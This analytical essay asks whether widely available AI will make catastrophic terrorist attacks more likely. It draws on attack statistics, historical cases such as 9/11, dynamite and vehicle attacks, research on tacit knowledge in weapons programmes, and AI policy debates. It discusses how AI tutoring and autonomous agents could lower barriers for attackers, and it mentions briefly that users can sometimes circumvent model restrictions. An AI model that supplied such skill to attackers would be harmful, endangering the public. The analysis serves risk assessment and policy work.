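A simpler version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least ten people. The chance that a given attack among them killed at least 2,749 people is 274.9 to the power of −1.4, or about one in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives an expected 0.38 attacks of that size, which means about a 32 percent chance of at least one.

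| Scenario | Attacks with at least 10 deaths | Exponent | Expected number killing 2,749 or more | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record for 1968–2007 | 994 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Twice as many attacks | 1,988 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Same number, heavier tail | 994 | 2.2 | 1.18 | 69% |

A new technology can therefore make a catastrophe more likely by increasing either the number of attacks or the share that are large. Lowering the exponent by 0.2, which raises that share, has a bigger effect than doubling the number of attacks.

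A change in the exponent would also be harder to notice. When it drops from 2.4 to 2.2, the median death toll among attacks that kill at least ten people rises only from about 16 to 18, but the expected number of attacks on the scale of 9/11 triples. With a sample of only 100 attacks that killed at least ten people, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.14, so a researcher could easily mistake a real drop of 0.2 for chance.

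### More attacks, but about the same mix of sizes

The exponent has shown no clear trend. Clauset and colleagues found values around 2 before 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards, which would mean large attacks had become rarer compared with small ones. But the database began to include most domestic attacks in 1998, and that probably explains the jump.

The years from 1998 to 2007 are easier to compare. Deadly attacks rose about twentyfold, from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They did not become noticeably larger, and the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 percent. Figures from Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues for 1970 to 2019 imply that about 9 percent of deadly attacks killed more than ten people, a similar share.

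With a fixed threshold of ten deaths, severe attacks increased along with smaller ones. The 2007 study concluded that only small attacks had multiplied, but it let the cut-off for a severe attack vary between periods, and the cut-off rose in the later years.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4 to 12 percent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19 to 46 percent if there were about 2,000, roughly the level of 2007, and 64 to 94 percent if there were 10,000. No such attack happened, which fits the two lower forecasts and counts somewhat against the highest, but one decade is too short to tell which curve is right.

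### How far to trust the curve

The power law held for each type of weapon, though with different exponents. The table lists the exponents from the 2007 study, which cover deaths and injuries together, and the 2013 estimates of the chance that each type of weapon would have produced an attack as deadly as the one in New York.

| Weapon | Exponent | Chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths, 1968–2007 |
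|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 2.5 | 37% |
| Fire | 1.9 | 14% |
| Firearms | 2.4 | 12% |
| Chemical or biological | 1.5 | 2% |
| Knives | 2.6 | 1% |

Chemical and biological weapons have the heaviest tail, but the estimate comes from only 19 attacks and depends strongly on the sarin attack in Tokyo, whose injury count in the database is too high. Even with that tail, such attacks were too rare to account for much of the risk. Fire, one of the oldest weapons, has a heavier tail than guns or explosives. In 1978, arsonists killed more than 400 people in a cinema in Abadan, Iran.

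Because the exponents differ, the overall curve depends on which weapons attackers choose. If many switched from guns to a weapon with a heavier tail, very large attacks would become more likely even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

The method treats all attacks worldwide as products of one process, although those by Colombian guerrillas, Iraqi suicide bombers and American loners have little in common. The pattern does not hold for each region or tactic separately, as Clauset and Wiegel note in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009). The worldwide estimate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one country.

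The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that the process producing them stays the same over time. But 9/11 led to the American invasion of Afghanistan and contributed to the invasion of Iraq, and thousands of attacks followed in both countries. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumptions can't be strictly true, but argue that they work well enough for worldwide totals over several decades.

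The shape of the tail is also uncertain. The 2007 study rejected a common alternative, the log-normal curve, which makes very large attacks rarer. The 2013 study could not rule out that curve, which produced the 11 percent estimate. When Clauset and Woodard repeated their analysis with the Global Terrorism Database, they got 53 percent, with a plausible range from 12 to 85 percent. These estimates all support the view that 9/11 was not a freak event, but none is precise enough for planning. They are even less reliable for attacks far larger than any in the data, because a curve can't show whether attackers could get a weapon capable of killing 100,000 people.

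One of two proposed explanations for the power law comes from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch. They suggest that a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially with planning time, while the plot's chance of being carried out falls exponentially because the police may find it or the plotters may give up. The exponent then depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a technology let plotters increase the potential toll about one-sixth faster, the exponent would fall from 2.4 to 2.2.

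The other explanation is that terrorist cells merge and break up at random and that a cell's death toll is proportional to its size. Clauset and Wiegel show that this leads to an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed one, but acknowledge that the assumptions may be unrealistic. The Oklahoma City bombing is a clear exception to the second assumption, since a handful of people killed 168. If technology increasingly lets small groups cause that many deaths, the link between a cell's size and its death toll will weaken further.

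### Airliners on 11 September 2001

The 9/11 attacks killed 2,997 people, according to START's *9/11, Ten Years Later* (2011): 2,764 in New York, 189 at the Pentagon and 44 in Pennsylvania. The next deadliest attack START had found since 1970 was in 1994, when Hutu militants killed more than 1,100 Tutsi refugees at a Catholic church in Rwanda. No other non-state attack since 1970 is known to have killed thousands of people at once, so 9/11 is the only clear case of catastrophic misuse in these records.

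The attackers used technology that had long been available. Jet airliners had carried the public for more than 40 years, and hijackers had been seizing them since the 1960s. CSIS notes that the attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. Some of the nineteen men learned to fly at ordinary flight schools, and the group then took over four aircraft with small knives and similar weapons.

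The September 11 attacks also substituted one weapon for another. The 1993 truck bomb had killed six people but left the World Trade Center towers standing. To destroy them with explosives, al-Qaeda would have needed a far larger bomb and a way to get it inside, and airliners full of fuel solved both problems.

The September 11 plan relied on a mistake by the airlines, which had taught crews to cooperate with hijackers because earlier hijackers had usually wanted money, the release of prisoners or a flight to another country. Within hours, passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened in New York and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Airlines later fitted stronger cockpit doors, and nobody has repeated the attack successfully.

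The deadliest attack in the record, on September 11, 2001, used an old technology in a new way, and no one could have predicted it from counts of users or sales. Flying had been getting cheaper and more common for decades, while hijackings of American aircraft had become rare, so someone tracking the spread of dangerous technologies in 2000 would have had little reason to worry about airliners.

### Trucks and vans

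On 14 July 2016 a man drove a rented truck into crowds on the seafront in Nice after the Bastille Day fireworks, killing 86 people. He killed more people than the gunman on Utøya did, without explosives or an accomplice in the truck.

People had been able to rent trucks for decades, so access can't explain why such attacks became common when they did. Al-Qaeda had suggested using vehicles as weapons in its magazine *Inspire* in 2010, and Islamic State called for such attacks in 2014. In the 16 months after the Nice attack, attackers drove vehicles into people in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. Publicity about Nice probably contributed to these attacks, as newspaper stories about dynamite had contributed to attacks in the 1880s.

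None of those later attacks killed more than 14 people. The Nice attack was unusually deadly because the truck was heavy, the crowd was dense and the road was long and straight. Cities have since put up barriers around many crowded places. Barriers are a cheap defence, but only where they are in place, and New Orleans was replacing the bollards on Bourbon Street when the street was attacked in January 2025.

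Attackers who switch to a different weapon can end up killing fewer people, as happened in Barcelona in August 2017. A jihadist cell accidentally blew up the house where it was making explosives. The next day one of its members drove a van down La Rambla, a busy pedestrian street, and killed 14 people. The cell had been preparing much larger bombings, so the loss of its explosives probably saved many lives.

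Substitution can therefore reduce the benefit of controlling a weapon without eliminating that benefit. But the substitute can occasionally be deadlier than the weapon the attacker could not get, as in Nice. Nobody knows how many of these drivers would have used guns or bombs if those weapons had been easier to get, so the average number of lives saved is uncertain.

### Commercial drones

Small drones are a newer example of a civilian product that attackers have adopted. In Mexico, drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). In Colombia, the Institute for Economics & Peace counts 77 drone attacks by guerrilla groups in 2024 and 2025 and says these groups copied methods from the war in Ukraine.

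This growth is much faster than the spread of dynamite or the Kalashnikov, and skills learned in war zones may be contributing to it. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. But cartel drone attacks had already multiplied before those reports appeared, so the cartels evidently learned much without such training.

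So far, drones seem to have affected the number of attacks more than the size of the largest ones. None of the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025 is described as a drone strike, though in one of them, militants in Burkina Faso used a drone to watch a barracks before gunmen killed 54 soldiers there. Small commercial drones carry only light loads, so one can rarely kill many people unless it reaches a dense crowd.

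On 5 October 2023, drones carrying explosives struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people, according to the country's health ministry. No group claimed the attack, and it is unclear whether the drones were commercial models or came from a military supplier.

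## Why have attacks been rarer than access would allow?

Almost any adult with a driving licence can rent a truck, and tens of millions of Americans own guns. In countries at peace, only a few people a year use either to kill ten or more others. There was a similar gap between access and use for dynamite in its day, and there is one for published chemistry. There are at least seven explanations. Several can be true at once, but they make different predictions, so the earlier cases can show where each holds.

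| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Few people want to kill on a large scale | Attacks stay rare even with weapons that need no skill, and rise when more people become willing to kill |
| Willing attackers lack competence | Attackers botch most attempts, and better-educated groups do more damage |
| Groups prefer weapons that already work | Attackers ignore a new weapon until someone shows that it works, then copy it quickly |
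| Skill does not travel in documents | Publication changes little, and experienced people succeed where readers fail |
| A necessary material stays scarce | No attacks happen while governments guard the material, whatever people know |
| Police catch plotters while they prepare | Plots that take long or involve many people fail more often than quick, solitary ones |
| Governments regulate after early attacks | Attacks are common at first, then fall where governments pass laws |

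### Weapons that need no skill

The rarity of truck attacks is the best evidence that few people want to kill on a large scale, because driving into a crowd takes no recipe, no supplier and hardly any skill. If many would-be mass killers had lacked only competence, they could have used trucks for decades, yet very few did. Russia after 1905 supports the same explanation, because killings soared when more people became willing to kill, although the weapons were not new.

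Even people who share a terrorist group's goals rarely act on them. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody et al., 2023) cites an estimate by Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko that about one sympathizer in a thousand does. That is a rough order of magnitude, but it fits the FBI's experience. The bureau had more than 3,000 terrorism investigations open in 2021, many of which will never lead to an attempted attack.

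If only one in a million of the 5.5 billion people online wanted to kill thousands, there would still be 5,500 of them. Truck attacks don't show how many such people exist. The attackers are willing to kill a dozen strangers at great risk to themselves, but someone who wants a far higher death toll may see no point in using a truck.

Most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. CSIS points out that even Islamic State has supporters and would not want to harm large numbers of them. Cults such as Aum Shinrikyo are an exception, as are people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want it to collapse. Many of these extremists want mass casualties, and they have no supporters to lose.

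### Engineers among the extremists

Many violent Islamist groups have had well-educated members, so a lack of education does not explain their failures. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, compiled a list of 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world and found educational information for 284 of them. Of those 284, 69 percent had attended university. Of the university attendees whose subject was known, 44 percent had studied engineering, compared with about 18 percent of male students in the same countries.

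Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that groups recruited engineers for their technical skills. A few specialists usually make a group's bombs, and many engineers in Hamas held senior posts with no technical function, although three of the four hijacker pilots on 11 September 2001 had studied engineering. Gambetta and Hertog think engineers joined for other reasons. Many were ambitious people whose careers had stalled in stagnant economies, and engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers.

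They also doubt that groups with more engineers were more destructive. The IRA, the Basque group ETA and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers drew mostly on poorly educated, working-class recruits, yet all were formidable bombers. These examples don't include death counts, so they can't rule out that engineers gave groups a modest advantage. But if a lack of general technical ability had been what held groups back, those full of engineers should have produced more advanced weapons, and they mostly used the same bombs and guns as everyone else.

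Of 265 Islamist extremists active in Western countries up to 2006, by contrast, Gambetta and Hertog could confirm that only 33, or 12.5 percent, had been to university. They had no information about the education of most of the others, but the jobs they could identify were all non-professional. A lack of competence therefore explains failed plots in the West better than it explains the choices of large groups in the Middle East.

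### Why groups stay with guns and bombs

Most groups avoid untested weapons, and they seem to weigh the drawbacks of familiar ones too. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) examines the choice between guns and bombs using data on more than 350 groups. A gunman is more exposed than a bomber, so a group with few recruits has reason to avoid shootings. A group that wants to govern people needs guns, because it can't keep order with bombs. Size and goals both affected the choice of weapon, although militias and groups with aims beyond one country did not fit the pattern.

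The plot behind the 2001 attacks shows what it takes for terrorists to develop a new kind of attack. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and his nephew Ramzi Yousef spent years refining plans against airliners, according to Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, and one of their test bombs killed a Japanese passenger. Mohammed was not a formal member of al-Qaeda when he first brought it the idea, and he had been free to experiment outside the organization. Al-Qaeda then provided the money and a safe base to carry out the plan. Even this plan used familiar methods. That fits the argument in *Terrorist Innovation*, a book chapter with Islamic State as its case study, that terrorists generally improve existing technology in small steps.

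The earlier cases only partly fit this explanation. Vehicle attacks spread after Nice, and Colombian guerrillas copied drone methods from the war in Ukraine, as it predicts. But the Fenians took up dynamite while armies were still rejecting it. Groups' caution about new weapons is also a fragile protection, because one well-publicized success with a new weapon could persuade many groups to adopt it at once.

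### What documents leave out

When Los Alamos was recruiting physicists to design the first atomic bomb, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go, saying the job would be too easy. Physicists expected the hard part to be producing the uranium and plutonium. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated, as the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent.

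*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone starting again would have to rediscover much of what the designers knew.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, gives an example from the second US weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in 1952. The designers there had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was only part of the problem. The beginners in the Nth Country Experiment, at the same laboratory, never had to build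 and test their design.

In biology, the main evidence comes from people who worked in Soviet and American weapons programmes. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed many of them and describes the results in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. At one new Soviet laboratory, leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. Experience with one microbe helps little with another, so a group that fails with one and switches has to start again.

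She also asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he kept thinking of other things the terrorists would need to know, and concluded that it was not so simple.

These accounts show that publishing a method does not pass on all the skill needed to use it, but they probably overstate the barrier for terrorists, because the Soviet and American governments wanted weapons that armies could rely on and a terrorist might settle for much less. Bad management also slowed both programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes rigid planning and faked results in the Soviet programme and repeated reorganizations in the American one. The Soviet Union still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria,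 and the sender of the anthrax letters apparently managed without any large organization.

Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme, but makes it slower and more expensive, with more early failures. He also points out that equipment can replace skills. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to run the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and now they buy a machine for it. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold with newer gene-editing tools. Past difficulty is therefore weaker evidence of future difficulty when the equipment is improving quickly.

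A teacher can also supply some of what a document leaves out. Levenson, in *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, writes that successful attackers usually combined several ways of learning. In 2017, an Islamic State controller in Syria directed a cell in Sydney. According to Binder, the cell gave up a plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals until the police stopped it. The controller kept the plot going through two setbacks that might have ended it if the plotters had been working from a manual.

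### How much difference do the police make?

Most terrorist plots that researchers know about fail. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots since 1993, of which 15 succeeded completely and ten in part. Eighty-two percent were at least partly foiled, usually through surveillance or an informant. In *The Plots that Failed* (2011), Dahl studied 176 failed plots against American targets and concluded that ordinary police work had stopped most of them, while imaginative intelligence analysis had stopped few.

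Preparing an attack gives the police a chance to discover it. In 61 of the 114 plots with enough detail, the authorities learned of the plan while the plotters were only communicating their intentions. Foiled plots more often involved bombs, while successful ones more often involved armed assaults. True loners were behind 14 percent of the plots, but 63 percent of the confirmed or possible loners had at least some success. These patterns help explain why attackers in Western countries have relied so much on guns and vehicles.

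Jensen, Doody and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,433 extremist crimes and plots, some of them non-violent, in the United States from 1990 to 2021. About 70 percent failed. The success rate fell from 48.4 percent in the 1990s to 25.4 percent in the most recent decade. An informant or a tip from a bystander cut a plot's chance of success by more than 90 percent, and plots that needed a hard-to-get weapon also failed more often.

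Some of these failures were never serious threats. In 12 of START's plots, the authorities knew of the plan from the beginning and let it continue until the last moment, mostly with undercover officers supplying fake weapons. Civil liberties groups object that people who plot alongside informants may be quite unlike people who kill (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2019, *American jihadi terrorism*). Informants are also more likely to hear about careless plotters, who might have failed anyway.

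The loss of plots to police action and other causes, which *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025) calls "plot attrition," leaves most of the gap unexplained, even if the figures are taken at face value. In the Norwegian dataset described in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2 percent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, so known plots of all kinds outnumbered launched attacks by about 2.4 to one. In START's American data, plots outnumbered attacks that had any success by nearly five to one.

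If the police had stopped none of these plots, there might have been two to five times as many attacks and many more deaths. But foiling plots doesn't explain why jihadists in a country with hundreds of millions of guns started only about five known plots a year. Fear of arrest may have kept others from starting, an effect that can't be measured by counting plots.

Scarce material and regulation explain less of the overall rarity of attacks. The shortage of fissile material is the best explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks, but shops openly sold dynamite, guns and many useful chemicals. Regulation usually came too late to explain why attacks were rare at first, as with dynamite in much of Europe. Later controls, such as airport screening and Australia's gun reform, probably prevented attacks, but attacks of those kinds were already very rare compared with the number of people who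 could have carried them out.

### The technologies compared

| Technology | What spread | What stayed scarce | Frequency of attacks | Severity of attacks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite and later explosives | Finished explosives, then ingredients and recipes | Willing attackers; later, large amounts of controlled materials | Very probably rose | Usually low, with a few very deadly attacks decades later | Moderate on frequency, weak on severity |
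| Automatic and semi-automatic guns | Finished weapons | Willing attackers; in many countries, legal access | Higher where more civilians own guns | Far higher than with knives; large magazines probably add deaths in the worst attacks | Fairly strong on frequency, moderate on severity |
| Chemical weapons knowledge | Published science, manuals and industrial chemicals | Trained chemists with time and a safe place to work | Rose in the early 1990s, fell after about 2000 | Usually low; 13 deaths in Tokyo | Moderate |
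| Biological weapons knowledge | Published science | Practical skill and harmful strains | Very low | Five deaths from the anthrax letters | Weak, because few people made serious attempts |
| Nuclear weapon design | Physics and design principles | Fissile material | No attacks | No attacks | Strong that knowledge was not enough, weak on the remaining risk |
| Strong encryption | Free software, then default settings | Weapons, expertise and willing attackers | No visible rise | No visible rise | Moderate against a large effect, weak against a small one |
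| Commercial drones | Finished devices | The ability to carry heavy loads | Rose quickly in some conflicts | Little effect so far on the largest attacks | Moderate on frequency, weak on severity |

Finished products changed the frequency of attacks more than published knowledge did. This could be because they take less skill to use, but many are also legal and useful, so they reached far more people than weapons manuals did. The comparison can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of wider availability.

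### Too little intent or too little skill?

Forecasts about AI misuse depend on why attacks have been rare. Giving everyone more capability will add few attacks if few people want to kill on a large scale, but it could add many if many people want to and can't.

Suppose one kind of catastrophic attack succeeds once a century on average. People might be trying ten times a century and succeeding one time in ten, or trying 1,000 times and succeeding one time in 1,000. Historians would see the same record of successes in both cases. If a new tool then raised each attempt's chance of success to one in two, there would be five successful attacks a century in the first case and 500 in the second.

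About 132 of the 593 events in Binder's database involved a biological agent, and roughly half of those involved toxins. That leaves fewer than two events a year worldwide involving a bacterium or virus, most of them far from a working weapon. These counts of plots suggest some interest in such weapons but give no sign that many determined people have kept trying and failing, though people who gave up early would leave no record.

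Trained microbiologists have rarely carried out attacks, which also suggests that few people intend to, although years of education and supervised work probably discouraged or exposed some dangerous people. A tool that taught the same skills to anyone would reach people who had not been screened in this way, including some of the mass shooters who try to beat earlier death tolls.

Intent and skill also affect each other. Few people seriously plan something they believe they can't do, so a tool that made a weapon look achievable could lead to attempts by people who had never considered it. Records of past plots would not show how many such people there are.

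The reason attacks have been rare differs by weapon. Most adults already have enough skill to kill with a truck or a factory-made gun, so these attacks are rare mostly because few people want to commit them, and better advice would add little. For nuclear weapons, the lack of material would stop even a skilled and willing group. Amateurs can injure people with chemicals, but making and spreading enough to kill hundreds takes training and time, so expert help could matter more. For biological weapons, intent and skill have both been scarce, and there have been too few serious attempts to tell which shortage has prevented more deaths.

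## In what ways is AI like the earlier technologies, and in what ways is it different?

The record of earlier technologies is reassuring about AI only if whatever kept attacks rare keeps working when a technology can teach, plan and write software. People who expect it to are making an argument of roughly this form:

1. Dangerous capabilities have spread widely before.
2. Catastrophic misuse stayed rare anyway.
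3. The causes of that rarity still hold.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the respects that matter.

If all four are true, cheap AI should not make catastrophic misuse much more likely.

A 2026 CSIS brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian makes a similar argument. They expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with low-level attackers becoming modestly more competent and no great increase in sophisticated attacks. Their main reason is that terrorist groups have usually preferred cheap methods that already work. They are less confident about biology, where they think even a small probability of catastrophe justifies continued vigilance.

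Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", use some of the same precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also gave up most of its controls on encryption, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not automatically restrict new technologies.

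That conclusion is about policy and is compatible with a serious risk. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can have the advantage for a time, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline. They also separate their view of misuse from their better-known claim that AI will change the economy slowly. Attackers, unlike companies, don't have to reorganize before they benefit from AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that a gradual start does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

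The historical half of the argument is sound, though often only knowledge of the technologies spread. Hacking tools also support it. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes, yet investigators have still not confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group. The argument also claims that what kept mass-casualty attacks rare still does so today, and that AI is similar enough to the earlier technologies. Both of those claims are much less certain.

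### A tutor instead of a manual

Unlike a manual, a chatbot lets a user describe a bad result, get a diagnosis and a suggestion, and come back after the next failure. CSIS notes that AI can help people iterate in this way, and that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Yet it also lists tacit knowledge among the main barriers that remain. These claims are in tension, because a large part of the tacit knowledge that separates an experienced scientist from a beginner is the ability to work out what went wrong. The rest is manual skill and sensory judgment, which on-screen advice conveys less well.

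This difference weakens the precedent of published chemical and biological knowledge. Manuals and journals did not lead to a wave of chemical or biological attacks, but they also could not answer readers' questions. Aum Shinrikyo made hundreds of tons of liquid that did not harm mice, and had nobody competent to explain why. The difference does not affect the precedents of trucks and factory-made guns, because their users did not need instruction. It also does not affect the precedent of nuclear weapons, because instruction does not provide the uranium needed to build one.

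Soviet virologists spent five years learning weapons work, which suggests that a beginner may take a long time to become competent even with a good tutor. Trials with novices can measure how much AI helps them, which no historical case can.

### Help with every step

A dangerous book or an expert accomplice usually helps with one part of a plot, while a single AI model can answer questions about chemistry, equipment, travel, money and how to avoid attention. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that one motivated person with AI help could do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money.

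The breadth of the help matters because a plot can fail at any step. In the earlier example of a four-step plot, perfect help with one step only doubled the chance of success, from one in 16 to one in eight. Modest help with all four steps, raising the chance of completing each from 50 to 70 percent, would nearly quadruple the plot's chance of success, to about one in four.

AI weakens the Aum Shinrikyo precedent most, because the group had capable chemists but the wrong kind of biologist. A group with a general-purpose AI adviser would have fewer such gaps in expertise. But broad advice helps little if one step remains almost impossible. For example, a group with no realistic way to get fissile material would have almost no chance of carrying out a nuclear plan, even if AI improved every other part of it.

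### Software that does the work

Every weapon discussed so far needed a person to use it, and encryption only hid what people were saying. An AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, can find a flaw in a system, write the code to exploit it and move further into the network with little supervision.

Kapoor and Narayanan also find a reassuring precedent in programs that search for software flaws. For years, anyone could download these programs, which found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. This is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about AI agents, because the older programs only found flaws. A skilled person still had to turn a flaw into a break-in, and the need for that skill helped limit attacks.

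The difference makes hacking tools and encryption less useful as precedents for AI, but it matters less for bombings and shootings, in which somebody has to take a weapon to a crowd. Its effect on deaths is also hard to estimate, because attacks carried out entirely by computer have killed very few people so far, and nobody knows how many might die if one shut down many hospitals or a power grid for weeks.

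### Change within months

Dynamite and semi-automatic rifles were on sale for decades before the deadliest American attacks with them, so governments had a long time to respond, though they often failed to use it. AI models improve noticeably within months, so laws, police methods and security measures designed for one generation of models may be out of date by the next. For the same reason, a test showing that one model was little help to an attacker is weak evidence about models released a year or two later.

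Because AI is changing so quickly, dynamite and guns are weaker precedents for how well societies will adapt to it. That speed matters much less for the comparison with vehicle attacks, which became common because more people wanted to carry them out, not because trucks had improved. A better AI model does not by itself make people want to attack, although it might encourage someone who already does. Established groups may also be slow to use new AI tools if they remain as cautious about untested methods as they have been.

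### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The writers usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. But they also note that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster and would be harder for inspectors to monitor. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

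For misuse by individuals and small groups, the most important difference between AI and nuclear technology is how they spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but not in how easily it spreads. Fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas an AI model is easy to copy once its developer releases the weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. On 26 May 2026, 368,944 text-generating models were available to download from the sharing site Hugging Face, according to CSIS. Many are variants of one another, and most are far less capable than the leading models.

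AI does have something like a chokepoint, but at a different stage. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so some researchers want governments to control chips as they control uranium. Hatz reports that supporters of this idea acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once a model has been trained, it can be copied without limit, and running a copy takes much less hardware than training, whereas every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material.

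Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that secrecy would delay it much longer. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader's security were as tight as Los Alamos's.

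Terrorists have never carried out a nuclear attack, but that gives no reason to expect that only a few people will have AI models. It is good evidence that a nuclear attack would be hard to carry out even with AI's help, because the attackers would still need fissile material.

Encryption software and weapons manuals are closer precedents for how AI can be copied, since both spread as files at almost no cost. Neither produced a visible rise in deaths, so the danger depends on how much a person can do with the copy, not on easy copying alone.

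### What still stands in an attacker's way

Physical attacks still need materials, equipment and someone to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on this in their discussion of biology, and they want governments to control access to what attackers need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Such controls would work the same way whether the buyer had learned from a textbook or a chatbot. They are most effective when an attacker needs something scarce or conspicuous, such as fissile material or a truckload of fertilizer, and less effective for chemicals that many businesses use.

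AI companies can also watch how people use the models they host. The publisher of *The Anarchist Cookbook* didn't know what its two million buyers were planning. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see the questions, refuse to answer, close the account or call the police. In this respect it is more like the chemical supplier that reported Khalid Aldawsari than the publisher of a manual or the maker of an encrypted app. But users can sometimes get around a model's restrictions, and a company can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. Monitoring therefore works best during the months when only hosted models have a given capability.

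Defenders have AI as well. CSIS describes systems that transcribe and translate phone calls, analyse purchases and connect scattered records. These could restore some of the information that police lost to encryption. But plotters are so rare that even a system with a low error rate can flag far more innocent people than plotters. If 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, and a system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

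Defence is also slower outside software. A company can fix a software flaw and send the correction to millions of computers in a day, but New Orleans was still replacing its bollards when a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Vaccine makers produced a Covid vaccine exceptionally fast, in under a year, but millions of people died before most of the world received it.

The factors that have kept mass-casualty attacks rare therefore still hold fairly well for nuclear weapons, guns and vehicles. They are least reliable for biological weapons, because those attacks were probably rare partly for lack of skill, and AI can supply some of that skill.

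### Easy nuclear weapons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people take too much comfort from having survived their inventions so far. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom.

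Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop their research, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder what secret was behind it, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed first.

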